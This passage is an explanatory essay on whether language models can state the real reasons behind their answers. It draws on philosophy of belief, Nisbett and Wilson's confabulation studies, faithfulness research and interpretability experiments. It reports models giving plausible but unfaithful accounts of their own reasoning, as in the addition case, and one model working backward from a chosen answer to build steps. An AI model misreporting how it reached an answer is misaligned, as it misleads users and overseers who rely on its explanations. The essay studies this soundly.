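# Can AI systems explain why they believe something, as well as how they concluded it?

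## Concluding something and believing it: two questions about reasons

When asked "why?", large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a fluent reason for almost anything they output. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether these are the model's actual reasons, partly because "why" can be a request for the steps that led to a conclusion or for whatever a belief is based on.

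Suppose a woman in Sydney tells a visitor that the embassy he needs is in Canberra. He asks why she concludes that, and she answers that embassies are in capitals and Canberra is Australia's capital. This is an inference from two claims to a third, and she can state it in full even if she drew it without conscious effort. He then asks why she believes that Canberra is the capital. She may have no inference to offer this time, because she never worked it out. A teacher told her, or she saw it on a map, or she has known it for so long that she can't remember learning it.

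The two answers are also open to different objections. If the visitor points out that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands but the embassies are in The Hague, her inference looks weaker, but her belief about Canberra doesn't change. To challenge that belief, he would need different evidence, such as an atlas that names another city.

A conclusion here is a claim that someone infers from other claims, whether or not anyone writes the steps down. A belief need not be a conclusion. Its ground, or what it rests on, may be another belief, evidence, perception, memory or someone's word.

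### Reasons for, reasons why, and her reason

Like "why", the word "reason" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sorts reasons by the question each one answers, using examples about action. If a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, a finance minister has a normative reason to introduce it, which is a consideration that really counts in favour of the tax. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The company's profit is then her motivating reason, the consideration in light of which she acts. For an honest minister, reducing child obesity is both the normative reason and the motivating one.

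An explanatory reason is anything that explains what happened. In the encyclopedia's example, Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. The supposed infidelity motivates him, but it can't explain the killing because it never took place. The explanation is that he believes she was unfaithful.

The same distinction applies to beliefs. Keeling (2022), in *Believing for a Reason is (at Least) Nearly Self-Intimating*, contrasts Sally, who expects rain because she sees grey clouds, with Gael, who thinks a bridge is dangerous because he is afraid of heights. The clouds are Sally's reason for her belief, whereas Gael's fear is only a reason why he has his. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of philosophical work on the subject, gives the starker case of Jessie, who has a brain lesion that makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs,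 but she has no reasons of her own for them.

For the woman in Sydney, the normative reasons for believing that Canberra is the capital include the fact that official documents name it as such, whether or not she has ever seen one. Her motivating reason, if she still has one, may be that her teacher said so. The explanatory reasons include the teacher's saying so, but also facts that don't support the claim, such as that her school drilled capitals every Friday and that she had a good memory at nine. Any of these could answer "why do you believe that?", so it is easy to give one kind of reason when the questioner wanted another.

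### A good argument that does no work

The basing relation is philosophers' term for the link between a belief and the grounds on which someone actually holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* explains that they need the term because people have many good reasons that play no part in what they believe. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, describes this as the difference between justified and merely justifiable belief. A belief is merely justifiable when the believer has good enough reasons for it but has not connected them to the belief in the appropriate way.

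In an odd example from Keeling, a character named Clara has a good argument for something she believes, but the argument is not why she believes it. In the morning she reads a headline that the president is in town. She agrees that the article is good evidence but doesn't form the belief. In the afternoon she develops, without knowing it, a reliable sixth sense, which gives her the belief that the president is in town. When asked why she believes it, she has no answer.

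The woman in Sydney could be in a milder version of Clara's position. Suppose she learned as an adult that the federal parliament sits in Canberra. She can now give a respectable argument for her belief, but the belief is decades older than the argument and would survive without it. If she cites the parliament, she is giving a reason for the belief, but probably not the reason she holds it.

Philosophers disagree about what connects a belief to the reason it is based on. On causal accounts, the reason must cause the belief in an appropriate way. An example from Alvin Plantinga, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why causing the belief isn't enough. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause his belief about the leg, but nobody would call it his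 evidence. Causal theorists also differ over whether the relevant cause is the original one or whatever sustains the belief now, which matters when people have forgotten how they learned something. Doxastic accounts instead require the believer to take the reason to be a good one. Keeling thinks basing requires both. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes two more accounts. On a dispositional account, a belief rests on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. On the other, it depends on what the believer would say if asked to defend the belief.

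The standard hard case is the philosopher Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer. All the evidence seems to show that the lawyer's client committed eight murders. The lawyer's cards say that the client is innocent of the eighth, and he believes them. Later he finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence, and he sees that it does. But the murders are so grisly, and the wish to have the culprit so strong, that the argument alone would never have convinced him. He believes in the client's innocence only because of the cards. Lehrer thought that the argument nonetheless gives the lawyer knowledge, which would mean that a reason can support a belief without causing it. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, and his reaction seems the better guide for anyone deciding whether to trust the lawyer's next opinion, since that person would want to know about the cards.

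These disputes matter for machines because each account of basing suggests a different test. If basing is causal, an investigator should look for the reason among the causes of the output and interfere with it. If it is dispositional, she should remove the reason and see whether the answer changes. If it depends on what the believer would say in the belief's defence, asking is most of the test, and a system that can always produce an argument will do very well.

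### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe where the weights come from. During pretraining the network processes a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words, which its developers have cut into tokens (whole words or pieces of words). Its task is to predict each token from the ones before it, that is, to estimate

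$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1}).$$

An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Post-training then adjusts them further, using sample conversations and people's rankings of responses. After that, the weights ordinarily stay fixed, so chatting with a user doesn't change them.

When a user types "What is the capital of Australia?", the network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers, computing new numbers called activations. A mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text, so the network can combine what it computes at "capital" with what it computes at "Australia". The network then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. "Canberra" gets a high probability, and the program adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text.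 Writing a long essay takes a few thousand repetitions of this step.

A language model can make inferences while producing an answer, even though no stage of the process retrieves a reason and attaches it to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". The researchers traced how internal patterns influenced one another using a stand-in for the network that was easier to interpret. A pattern for Dallas promoted one for Texas, which together with a pattern for "capital" promoted "Austin". To check this in the real model, they suppressed the Texas pattern and activated the one for California instead, which changed the output to "Sacramento".

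The text never mentioned Texas, so the model reached its conclusion through an unwritten middle step, though the team also found a shortcut running alongside this two-step route. The facts it used, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the Texan capital, came directly from the weights, much as "Canberra" does. A single computation can thus contain both an inference and the uninferred claims that feed it, the two halves of the Canberra conversation. The experiment leaves unclear how common this is, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes.

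Millière and Buckner report a range of views on whether a claim stored in a model's weights counts as a belief, from calling such talk a category error to taking it literally. One worry they describe is that a model may assert a claim under one phrasing and deny it under another. Another is that no one has a dependable way to detect a model's beliefs. Some classifiers that seemed to detect whether a model internally represented a sentence as true or false did worse than chance on the negations of the same sentences. A working definition avoids most of these problems. For present purposes, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim and relies on it fairly stably across contexts, as when it uses the claim that Canberra is Australia's capital in a quiz, an itinerary and directions to an embassy. This definition leaves open whether the model has a mind.

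### How it produces an explanation

Models generate two kinds of text that look like reasons, and they differ mostly in timing. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The network computes the answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer. A self-explanation is written after the answer, in response to a question, so it cannot have helped produce the answer and can at best describe what did.

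Addition provides an example of a self-explanation that doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and got 95. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum (near 92), while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned the two abilities separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training data, and it learned to add through whatever weight adjustments made its sums come out right. In the terms used above, the schoolbook method is an excellent normative reason for answering 95, but the model didn't use it to get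 this answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues from similar considerations that genuine introspection is unlikely, because self-explanations come from the same prediction process as all other output, without access to information about that process. The paper is right that the process is the same, but its conclusion is a little hasty. Attention carries information forward from earlier positions, so the computation behind a later explanation could in principle draw on what the network computed while it was answering. This evidently didn't produce an accurate account in the addition case, and experiments are needed to find out whether it ever does.

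So where might a model's reasons lie? There are four candidates.

| Place | What it might hold in the Canberra case | Can the model read it as text? |
|---|---|---|
| Current text | A travel guide, pasted in by the user, that names the capital | Yes |
| Written reasoning | "Embassies stand in capitals, and the capital is Canberra" | Yes, once written |
| Weights | Whatever makes "Canberra" likely after "the capital of Australia is" | No |
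| Training data | The encyclopedia pages and quiz lists from which the model learned it | No |

Activations do not count as a fifth, because the network computes them each time from the text and the weights. The model has no copy of its training data to consult. If a search tool fetches a page from that data, the page becomes part of the current text, but the model may not have learned anything from it in training.

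Models often don't draw their answers from the text they can read. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite findings that a model may keep labelling a text as positive or negative after experimenters remove every word that expresses sentiment, and may answer questions about a text that lacks the necessary information. Similarly, a model that quotes the pasted travel guide as its source for Canberra might have output "Canberra" without the guide.

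### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems distinguish between plausible and faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. The schoolbook account of how the model added 36 and 59 to get 95 is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing, as when a model gets something wrong and correctly reports the silly association that led to its answer.

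Jacovi and Goldberg's main warning is about how explanations are evaluated. People cannot judge faithfulness by whether an explanation sounds right, because if they knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system decides. The worst case is when someone mistakes plausibility for faithfulness and acts on it. For example, a judge might read a persuasive rationale for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assume that it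 describes the model's reasoning.

They also asked researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic will always find inputs where the two differ. It is more useful to ask how faithful a kind of explanation is for a particular model and task.

Even that is hard to measure. Many tests alter the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies it should. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that language models' outputs vary from run to run on identical input, and that deleting a comma can change an answer, so a change in output may have little to do with the reason being tested. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis largely about such tests, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available measures rest on different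 assumptions and can give different results.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that critics who fault models for not reporting their own mechanisms have misunderstood the question. Someone who asks "why did you say that?" wants reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense, not a list of activations, and people also answer such questions without mentioning neurons. This is a fair point against the more literal-minded critics, and it fits the first Canberra question quite well: if the visitor only wants to know whether embassies are usually in capitals, any sound argument will do. But it leaves out the motivating reason, the consideration on which the answer in fact depended, which is different from both a list of activations and a justification that merely makes sense. The visitor wants the motivating reason when he asks where she got the idea, and so does anyone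 trying to judge how reliable the next answer will be. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the corresponding point about evidence: a coherent rationale shows that a model can generate rationales, but not that it has identified the source of a decision.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies the basing relation to language models, arguing that a good explanation and a good action are not enough without a proper link between them. The experiments had models improve two kinds of software process. In compiler optimisation, where the relevant causes are mostly hidden, the rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. In tuning the settings of a learning algorithm, where the causes are easier to observe, the rate of correct explanations was 30 points higher.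 These results are good evidence that models can explain correctly without acting successfully, and the reverse, at least in these two domains. They are weaker evidence about basing, because Chacón Sartori scored an explanation by whether it was true of the software, and a model might act on a false theory of a compiler and report that theory faithfully.

One more term is needed. A believer is reasons-responsive if it recognises reasons for and against a belief and changes the belief accordingly.

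There are three competing views of what a language model does when it gives reasons. The most sceptical is that one process produces the answer and another then invents a justification of the sort people usually give. People with a more hopeful view accept that this often happens, but think models can observe and report some of their own reasoning. Others think both sides misunderstand what giving a reason is. They say that to give a reason is to take on a commitment that the speaker must then defend or withdraw, and that a speaker can do this without reporting any causes.

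The views lead to different expectations, or attach different importance to the results, on five points:

1. whether the reasoning a model writes before an answer helps to produce it;
2. whether the reasons a model states predict what it will do when the case changes;
3. whether its reports about itself depend on the internal states they describe;
4. whether it can tell where a belief came from;
5. whether its beliefs change when the reasons for them do.

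## The view that models invent their reasons afterwards

On the most sceptical view, a language model reaches an answer by one process and explains it by another, and the explanation is no better connected to the real cause than a bystander's guess. People who hold this view can accept that the explanations are sometimes true, which they think happens when the reason that sounds right is also the real one. Two psychologists made nearly the same claim about people in 1977, and much of the argument about machines follows theirs.

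### How shoppers explained their choice of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) note that a man can give his mother's maiden name at once, but if asked how he came up with it, he can only say that it came to him. Yet he has plenty to say about why he likes a colleague or took a job. They suspected that he could observe the process hardly any better in these cases, and they wanted to know where his fluent answers came from.

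They found their best-known evidence by accident. While trying unsuccessfully to manipulate the smell of garments on display, they noticed that the garments' position affected people's choices. In one version, an interviewer supposedly running a consumer survey showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality, and why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

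In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon". This raised the average rate at which they later gave certain target words, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in these situations consult a theory about what usually makes people do this sort of thing, often one shared by everyone around them, rather than look back at what happened in their minds. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and judge the applicant in four ways. The files varied in five respects, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then reported how each factor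 had influenced each judgement. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such factors would influence their own judgements. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and the factors' real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
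| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to matter, but the outsiders were just as accurate. On the other three judgements, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson therefore counted a report as a sign of self-awareness only if it was more accurate than the guess of an observer who had just a general description of the situation. The same test suits language models, because their explanations of easy questions will often be correct but no better than what any reader could supply.

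The studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics who reanalysed the applicant study objected to its statistics and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tested only knowledge of the causes of a decision process, not introspection of the process itself. That may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't much help someone who asks for a reason because she wants to know what made the difference. The philosopher Constantine Sandis has a more radical objection, that the psychologists confused people's reasons with the causes of their behaviour.

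### When people's reports are reliable

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) is the most useful reply because it predicts which reports will be accurate. Ericsson and Simon argue that people can report what they attend to because they hold it briefly in short-term memory. If people think aloud while they work, or report immediately afterwards, their reports are usually accurate but may be incomplete. If they are asked about something they never attended to, they have nothing to remember, so they infer an answer. They also have little to report about steps that practice has made automatic.

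Ericsson and Simon could point to cases in which people reported their thinking very accurately. In one card-sorting experiment, people announced the rule they were following and then put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked different kinds of questions. Subjects could answer some from general knowledge, without consulting their memories. Other questions came too late for subjects to remember their thinking. Still others asked for comparisons that no one had made at the time. A subject who goes through only one version of an experiment, for example, can't remember why he behaved differently from people in another version.

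The two papers disagree less than their reputations suggest, as both predict that people will invent a reason when asked about a cause they never noticed. The shoppers presumably never thought of position as a reason, so they had nothing about it to recall. For a language model, a lot depends on what could serve as short-term memory. Written reasoning is the obvious candidate, because it comes before the answer and the model can still read it afterwards. A model that answers without written reasoning and then has to explain itself has the same problem as the shoppers, unless its internal states carry the information forward.

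### The argument about models

The sceptical argument has three premises:

1. A model produces its explanation in a later computation than its answer.
2. Training rewards explanations that people accept.
3. Nothing in training requires an explanation to depend on what caused the answer.

If all three hold, models should explain themselves as the shoppers did, plausibly but accurately only where the plausible reason is the real one.

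Eftekharizadeh (2026) writes in *What Would Falsify It?* that the information that explains an answer may exist in the model's weights and activations, but nothing guarantees that the model uses it when explaining the answer. The explanation comes from a further pass through the network, which starts from a text that already contains the answer, so the network could construct a story from the answer alone. No one disputes that the explanation comes later, but people also explain their choices after making them, and lateness alone doesn't make an explanation an invention. The sceptic must also argue that the later computation can't reach the earlier causes or doesn't use them. Defenders of introspection reply that a network stores internal states from earlier in the text and can draw on them.

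A raw model continues a text with words that are likely to come next. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, says human feedback skews it slightly towards the likely words that users and raters would approve of. Raters see an explanation but not the activations behind the answer, so they can't reward the model for describing those correctly. Chacón Sartori similarly argues that models learn to produce what the philosopher Peter Lipton called "lovely" explanations, which are simple and elegant, rather than likely ones, which are probably true.

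This is a problem only when the loveliest explanation is not the likeliest. Suppose a model calls a film review negative and explains that the reviewer used the word "dreadful". Raters would approve, and the explanation is probably right. The premise matters most in cases like the stockings, where nobody would think of the real cause or accept it.

Models learn many things that training doesn't strictly require, so the sceptic can't rely only on the claim that nothing in training requires a model to draw on the original cause of its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds numbers in an odd way that nobody told it to use. If drawing on the causes of its earlier output helped a model predict what comes next, training might favour that ability without anyone intending it. The sceptic therefore also needs to claim that, in training, a guess from the visible text is nearly always as useful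 as information about the real cause. This seems plausible for simple questions, but it is an empirical claim.

Eftekharizadeh tested directly whether what influences a model's answer also influences its explanation. The experiments, on four models, added a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong answer. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that answer, but in three of the four, at most 1.8% of the explanations cited the expert. The sentence might still influence an explanation without appearing in it, so Eftekharizadeh altered the internal pattern that encoded which option the expert had named, and measured whether the computation behind the explanation changed.

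In one model it shifted considerably. But a decoy pattern, fitted to scrambled labels by the same procedure, produced 61 to 76% of that shift, so most of it had nothing to do with the expert's choice. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but in that case the real and decoy edits differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments do not settle whether access exists.

The general argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats a self-explanation as better than an informed outsider's guess, but it can't show that every self-explanation is invented.

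### How a model added 36 and 59

The addition example from Anthropic's March 2025 research is good evidence for the sceptics because the researchers could compare the model's explanation with a trace of the calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit, but it said it had used the method taught in school.

Neither of the model's two paths could have determined the answer alone, since many numbers are near its estimate of 92 and many end in 5. Together they give 95, because it is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 (the next nearest, 85, is seven away).

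The model's description was partly right, because column addition and the model's own method both use the final digits. But column addition works from right to left and needs the carried 1 to get the tens right. The model runs two paths side by side and gets the tens from the rough estimate, and no carried 1 appears in the traced calculation.

The explanation also clearly fails Nisbett and Wilson's test, since anyone who went to primary school could have given it without knowing anything about the model. The case fits the premises of the sceptical argument well too, because the explanation came after the answer and was the one people would expect.

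Still, this case is about as favourable to the sceptic as any could be, because Ericsson and Simon would not expect a person to report accurately on a step as fast and automatic as getting 15 from 6 and 9. A model that writes out the columns before it answers is in a different situation, because what it writes may affect the result. The finding is also old and concerns a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. It shows that a model can do one thing and report another, seemingly sincerely, but not how often current models do so.

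Addition isn't a case of rationalisation either, because the model had no conclusion to defend. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research, describes a mathematical example that comes closer, in which Claude settled on the number a calculation should end with and then worked out steps to reach it.

### Explanations without a basis

In Chacón Sartori's version of the sceptical view, language models lack a proper basing relation between their explanations and what they do. In Chacón Sartori's terms, an explanation is coherent if its steps fit together, and grounded if the mechanism it describes matches the changes people can observe. An explanation could be both and still have nothing to do with why the model acted as it did.

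The same work offers a measure that helps to predict when a model will have to fall back on guesswork. Let $C$ stand for the factors that really determine an outcome and $O$ for what the reasoner can observe. The "observability gap" is

$$\text{Gap}(C, O) = 1 - \frac{I(O;C)}{H(C)},$$

where $H(C)$ is the initial uncertainty about the causes and $I(O;C)$ is the amount of it that the observations remove. At 0, the observations settle what the causes are. Near 1, they are almost no help, and the reasoner has to rely on prior expectations.

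Chacón Sartori applies the measure to software, but it also makes sense for a model's own processing. If a model can use only the visible text, the gap is small for the film review containing "dreadful" and large for the sum, because "36 + 59 = 95" doesn't show which method produced the 95.

Models could invent their reasons afterwards and still have a basis for what they output. In the Dallas example, replacing the model's internal pattern for Texas with the one for California changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". On a causal account of basing, this is decent evidence that the answer was based partly on Dallas being in Texas. In a case like the sum, the model would then have a basis for its answer but describe a different one. But a cause is not enough for philosophers who think that basing also requires the believer to consider the reason a good one.

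Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, makes this demand of explainable AI, a family of techniques for explaining the outputs of systems whose workings are too complex for people to follow. Suppose such a technique shows that an applicant's postcode lowered her credit score. Graff argues that, under both of the main kinds of theory about reason explanations, the postcode is only a cause of the lower score and not the system's reason for it.

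On one kind of theory, a person's reasons are some of her causal or dispositional states. But someone who acts for a reason also treats it as counting in favour of what she does, and Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box system could amount to that attitude. On the other kind, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must then be able to answer accurately, on the decision-maker's behalf, questions such as why the postcode *should* matter. This assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs, which Graff thinks black-box systems lack. Graff worries that talk of reasons will lead users to expect too much of these systems and rely on them too heavily.

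*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025), a technical proposal, takes the opposite approach. It treats neurons, the small computing units in a network, as reasons that support propositions to different degrees. Intervening on a network according to these reasons changes its behaviour as expected. This is useful evidence about causes, but Graff could accept it, because a neuron can make an output more likely without the network taking anything to count in favour of that output.

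A common reply is that people are just as opaque. They can't give a full causal account of their decisions either, and others usually accept a simplified reason, so it seems unfair to ask more of machines. The stocking study appears to support this. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that the comparison fails because the reasons people give also help to regulate what they do, and AI explanations do not.

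Graff's argument is about explanations that come from outside a system, so it is hard to apply to chatbots, which can offer their own explanations. A chatbot that declines a loan can also say why postcodes should matter, and keep defending that view if the applicant objects. This meets the demand for answers to normative questions but not the demand for accuracy, because the argument may have played no part in the decision. It is a separate question whether a chatbot has any beliefs for its answers to express.

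### Whether there is a belief to explain

Shanahan (2022) argues that a simple question-answering system does not, properly speaking, have beliefs. Asked which country lies south of Rwanda, such a system may answer "Burundi", as a person would, but the model at its core only estimates which words are likely to follow. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing where Burundi is, just as no one learns a fact about the world by knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle". To have beliefs about the world, a system must be able to update them on evidence from the world, and a simple system of this kind has no way to check its answers against such evidence.

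If Shanahan is right, asking such a system "why do you believe that?" wrongly assumes that it has beliefs. Its reply wouldn't even be a false report of its grounds, because it would have no belief to give grounds for.

Shanahan finds it harder to settle whether models can reason than whether they have beliefs, because logic doesn't depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and a system can work this out without contact with any squirgles. So a model could perhaps draw conclusions without having beliefs. In that case, how it concluded something and why it believes it would be even more separate questions than they are for people.

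Shanahan explained in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that the 2022 paper was about when the word "belief" is appropriate without caveats, and was not claiming, as some readers thought, that models are nothing but predictors of words. The word best fits creatures that find things out and adjust what they say and do. Someone who wants to know whether a pot is full of water, for example, can go and look. Shanahan thinks the need for caution lessens as developers add images, web searches, the ability to run code and eventually bodies. Many chatbots now have at least the first three, so the 2022 conclusion about a simple question-answering system doesn't automatically apply to them.

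In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein instead ask first whether models have internal representations of the world, and then whether they have the stable dispositions to act that most theories of belief also require.

Their main example for representations is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program could determine from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model was using this representation, because when the researchers edited the activations to change the position, its predicted moves changed to match. Without that test, the result might show only that the activations contained enough information for the separate program to reconstruct the board.

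Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence for representations in language models quite strong. They leave open whether models have beliefs, because it isn't clear that the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals and plans.

The sceptic's argument requires only that models have internal representations. Saying that a model invents its reasons implies that something else produced the answer. An internal representation of a board position could have done so, whether or not anyone calls it a belief. Denying that models have beliefs doesn't strengthen the sceptic's case. It removes the question of why a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but the model can still be wrong about how it got 95.

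## The view that models can observe some of their own reasoning

A model that misreports how it got 95 could still report other parts of its processing accurately. On the more hopeful view, some of a model's reports about its internal states are true because of those states. A model's report that it was unsure of an answer is introspective if the uncertainty caused the report in the right way, whether or not being unsure feels like anything to the model.

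Much of the argument is about what "in the right way" means. But the view also requires a way for the cause of an answer to affect a report the model writes later.

### How an explanation could reach an earlier computation

In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, a later pass through the network can use more than the words. The sceptics' point that an explanation comes from a later pass is therefore not decisive.

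Suppose the user types "36 + 59 =". At each layer, the network derives three further lists from each token's list of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what sort of information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what sort is available there, and the value is the information itself. The layer compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at every position up to $t$, and then takes a weighted average of the values:

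$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. The better a query matches a key, the more weight $a$ that key's position gets. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) notes that tokens affect one another only through this operation, and that the model stores the keys and values of all past tokens to avoid recomputing them.

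In the first layer, the key and value at "=" reflect little more than the symbol. Several layers up, they reflect what the network has computed at that position, which might include the rough estimate of 92 and the final digit 5. If the user then asks how the model got "95", its attention layers can read the values stored at "=" and at the words of the question as it generates each token of the explanation. So information about the method could still be available when the model describes it.

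Deleting the store between the two messages makes no real difference. A token's numbers never depend on the tokens after it, so running the same network over the same text produces the same numbers at "=", apart from rounding. A different model given the same conversation computes its own numbers. This is why defenders of the view expect models to have privileged access, meaning information about their own states that outside observers lack. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the hypothesis as a claim about what models can do "under appropriate elicitation", not about everything they say about themselves.

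This route is seriously restricted because attention at a given layer can read only what that same layer stored for earlier tokens. As *information flow in transformers* explains, only some later operations can use a value the network has computed. If the network first computes a result in its last few layers, only those layers can read it at the next token, which leaves little processing to put it into words.

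In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found a pattern that fits this view. They trained a model to make choices for fictitious characters with hidden preferences, and it learned to choose well long before it could describe the preferences accurately. By the time it could describe them, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. They suspect that this move allowed the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use the information.

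A model may also have access to traces of its reasoning without using them to explain its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku had access to the stored values at "=", but its explanation still described carrying the 1. The model's attention queries come from trained weights. Unless training has shaped some of those queries to pick out traces of a method when someone asks about it, the attention layers will give those traces little weight or use them only to predict the next digit.

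To show that a model uses its stored values when it reports on its reasoning, an experimenter has to change those values and see whether the report changes. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered only what a model had stored for an earlier part of a conversation. The model could detect the change under some prompts, though by default it denied that anything had changed. Models can therefore use stored values in their reports, but this doesn't show whether they do so when they explain how they did a sum.

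### Lindsey's four criteria

Jack Lindsey, who was also first author on the addition research, sets out four criteria for an introspective report in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025).

Imagine a user asks a model where an embassy is, and it replies, "Possibly Canberra, though it might be Sydney." The user asks how sure it was, and it says, "I was unsure." Suppose this is true, because the network had given the two cities almost the same probability, which made the model hedge. But suppose the model arrived at "I was unsure" by rereading its hedges.

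| Criterion | What it requires | "I was unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report describes the internal state correctly | Passes, because the probabilities were close |
| Grounding | The report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have changed it | Passes, because a clear favourite would have meant no hedging and no report of doubt |
| Internality | The influence doesn't run through the model's own output | Fails, because the model relied on hedges that the user can also read |
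| Metacognitive representation | The network represents the fact that it is in that state, and the report comes from this | Unclear from the words alone |

If the model had said only "Canberra" and its uncertainty had still led it to report doubt, the report would also meet the internality criterion.

An accurate self-report is not enough to show that a model can observe its own internal states. A model may correctly call itself a transformer only because training taught it to say so. *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* describes a less obvious case, in which whatever changes a model's internal state also changes its report directly. For example, training might make a model cautious and separately teach it to say that it is cautious. The report would then be accurate, but the caution would not have influenced it.

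Lindsey added the fourth criterion because of a different kind of case, in which researchers stimulate a model's neurons so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as anyone might, and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The report is accurate and has an internal cause, but the model need not have recognised anything about itself.

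Lindsey avoids this problem by asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought, since an urge to say "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Some Claude models passed this kind of test in a minority of trials. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

### A lighter definition

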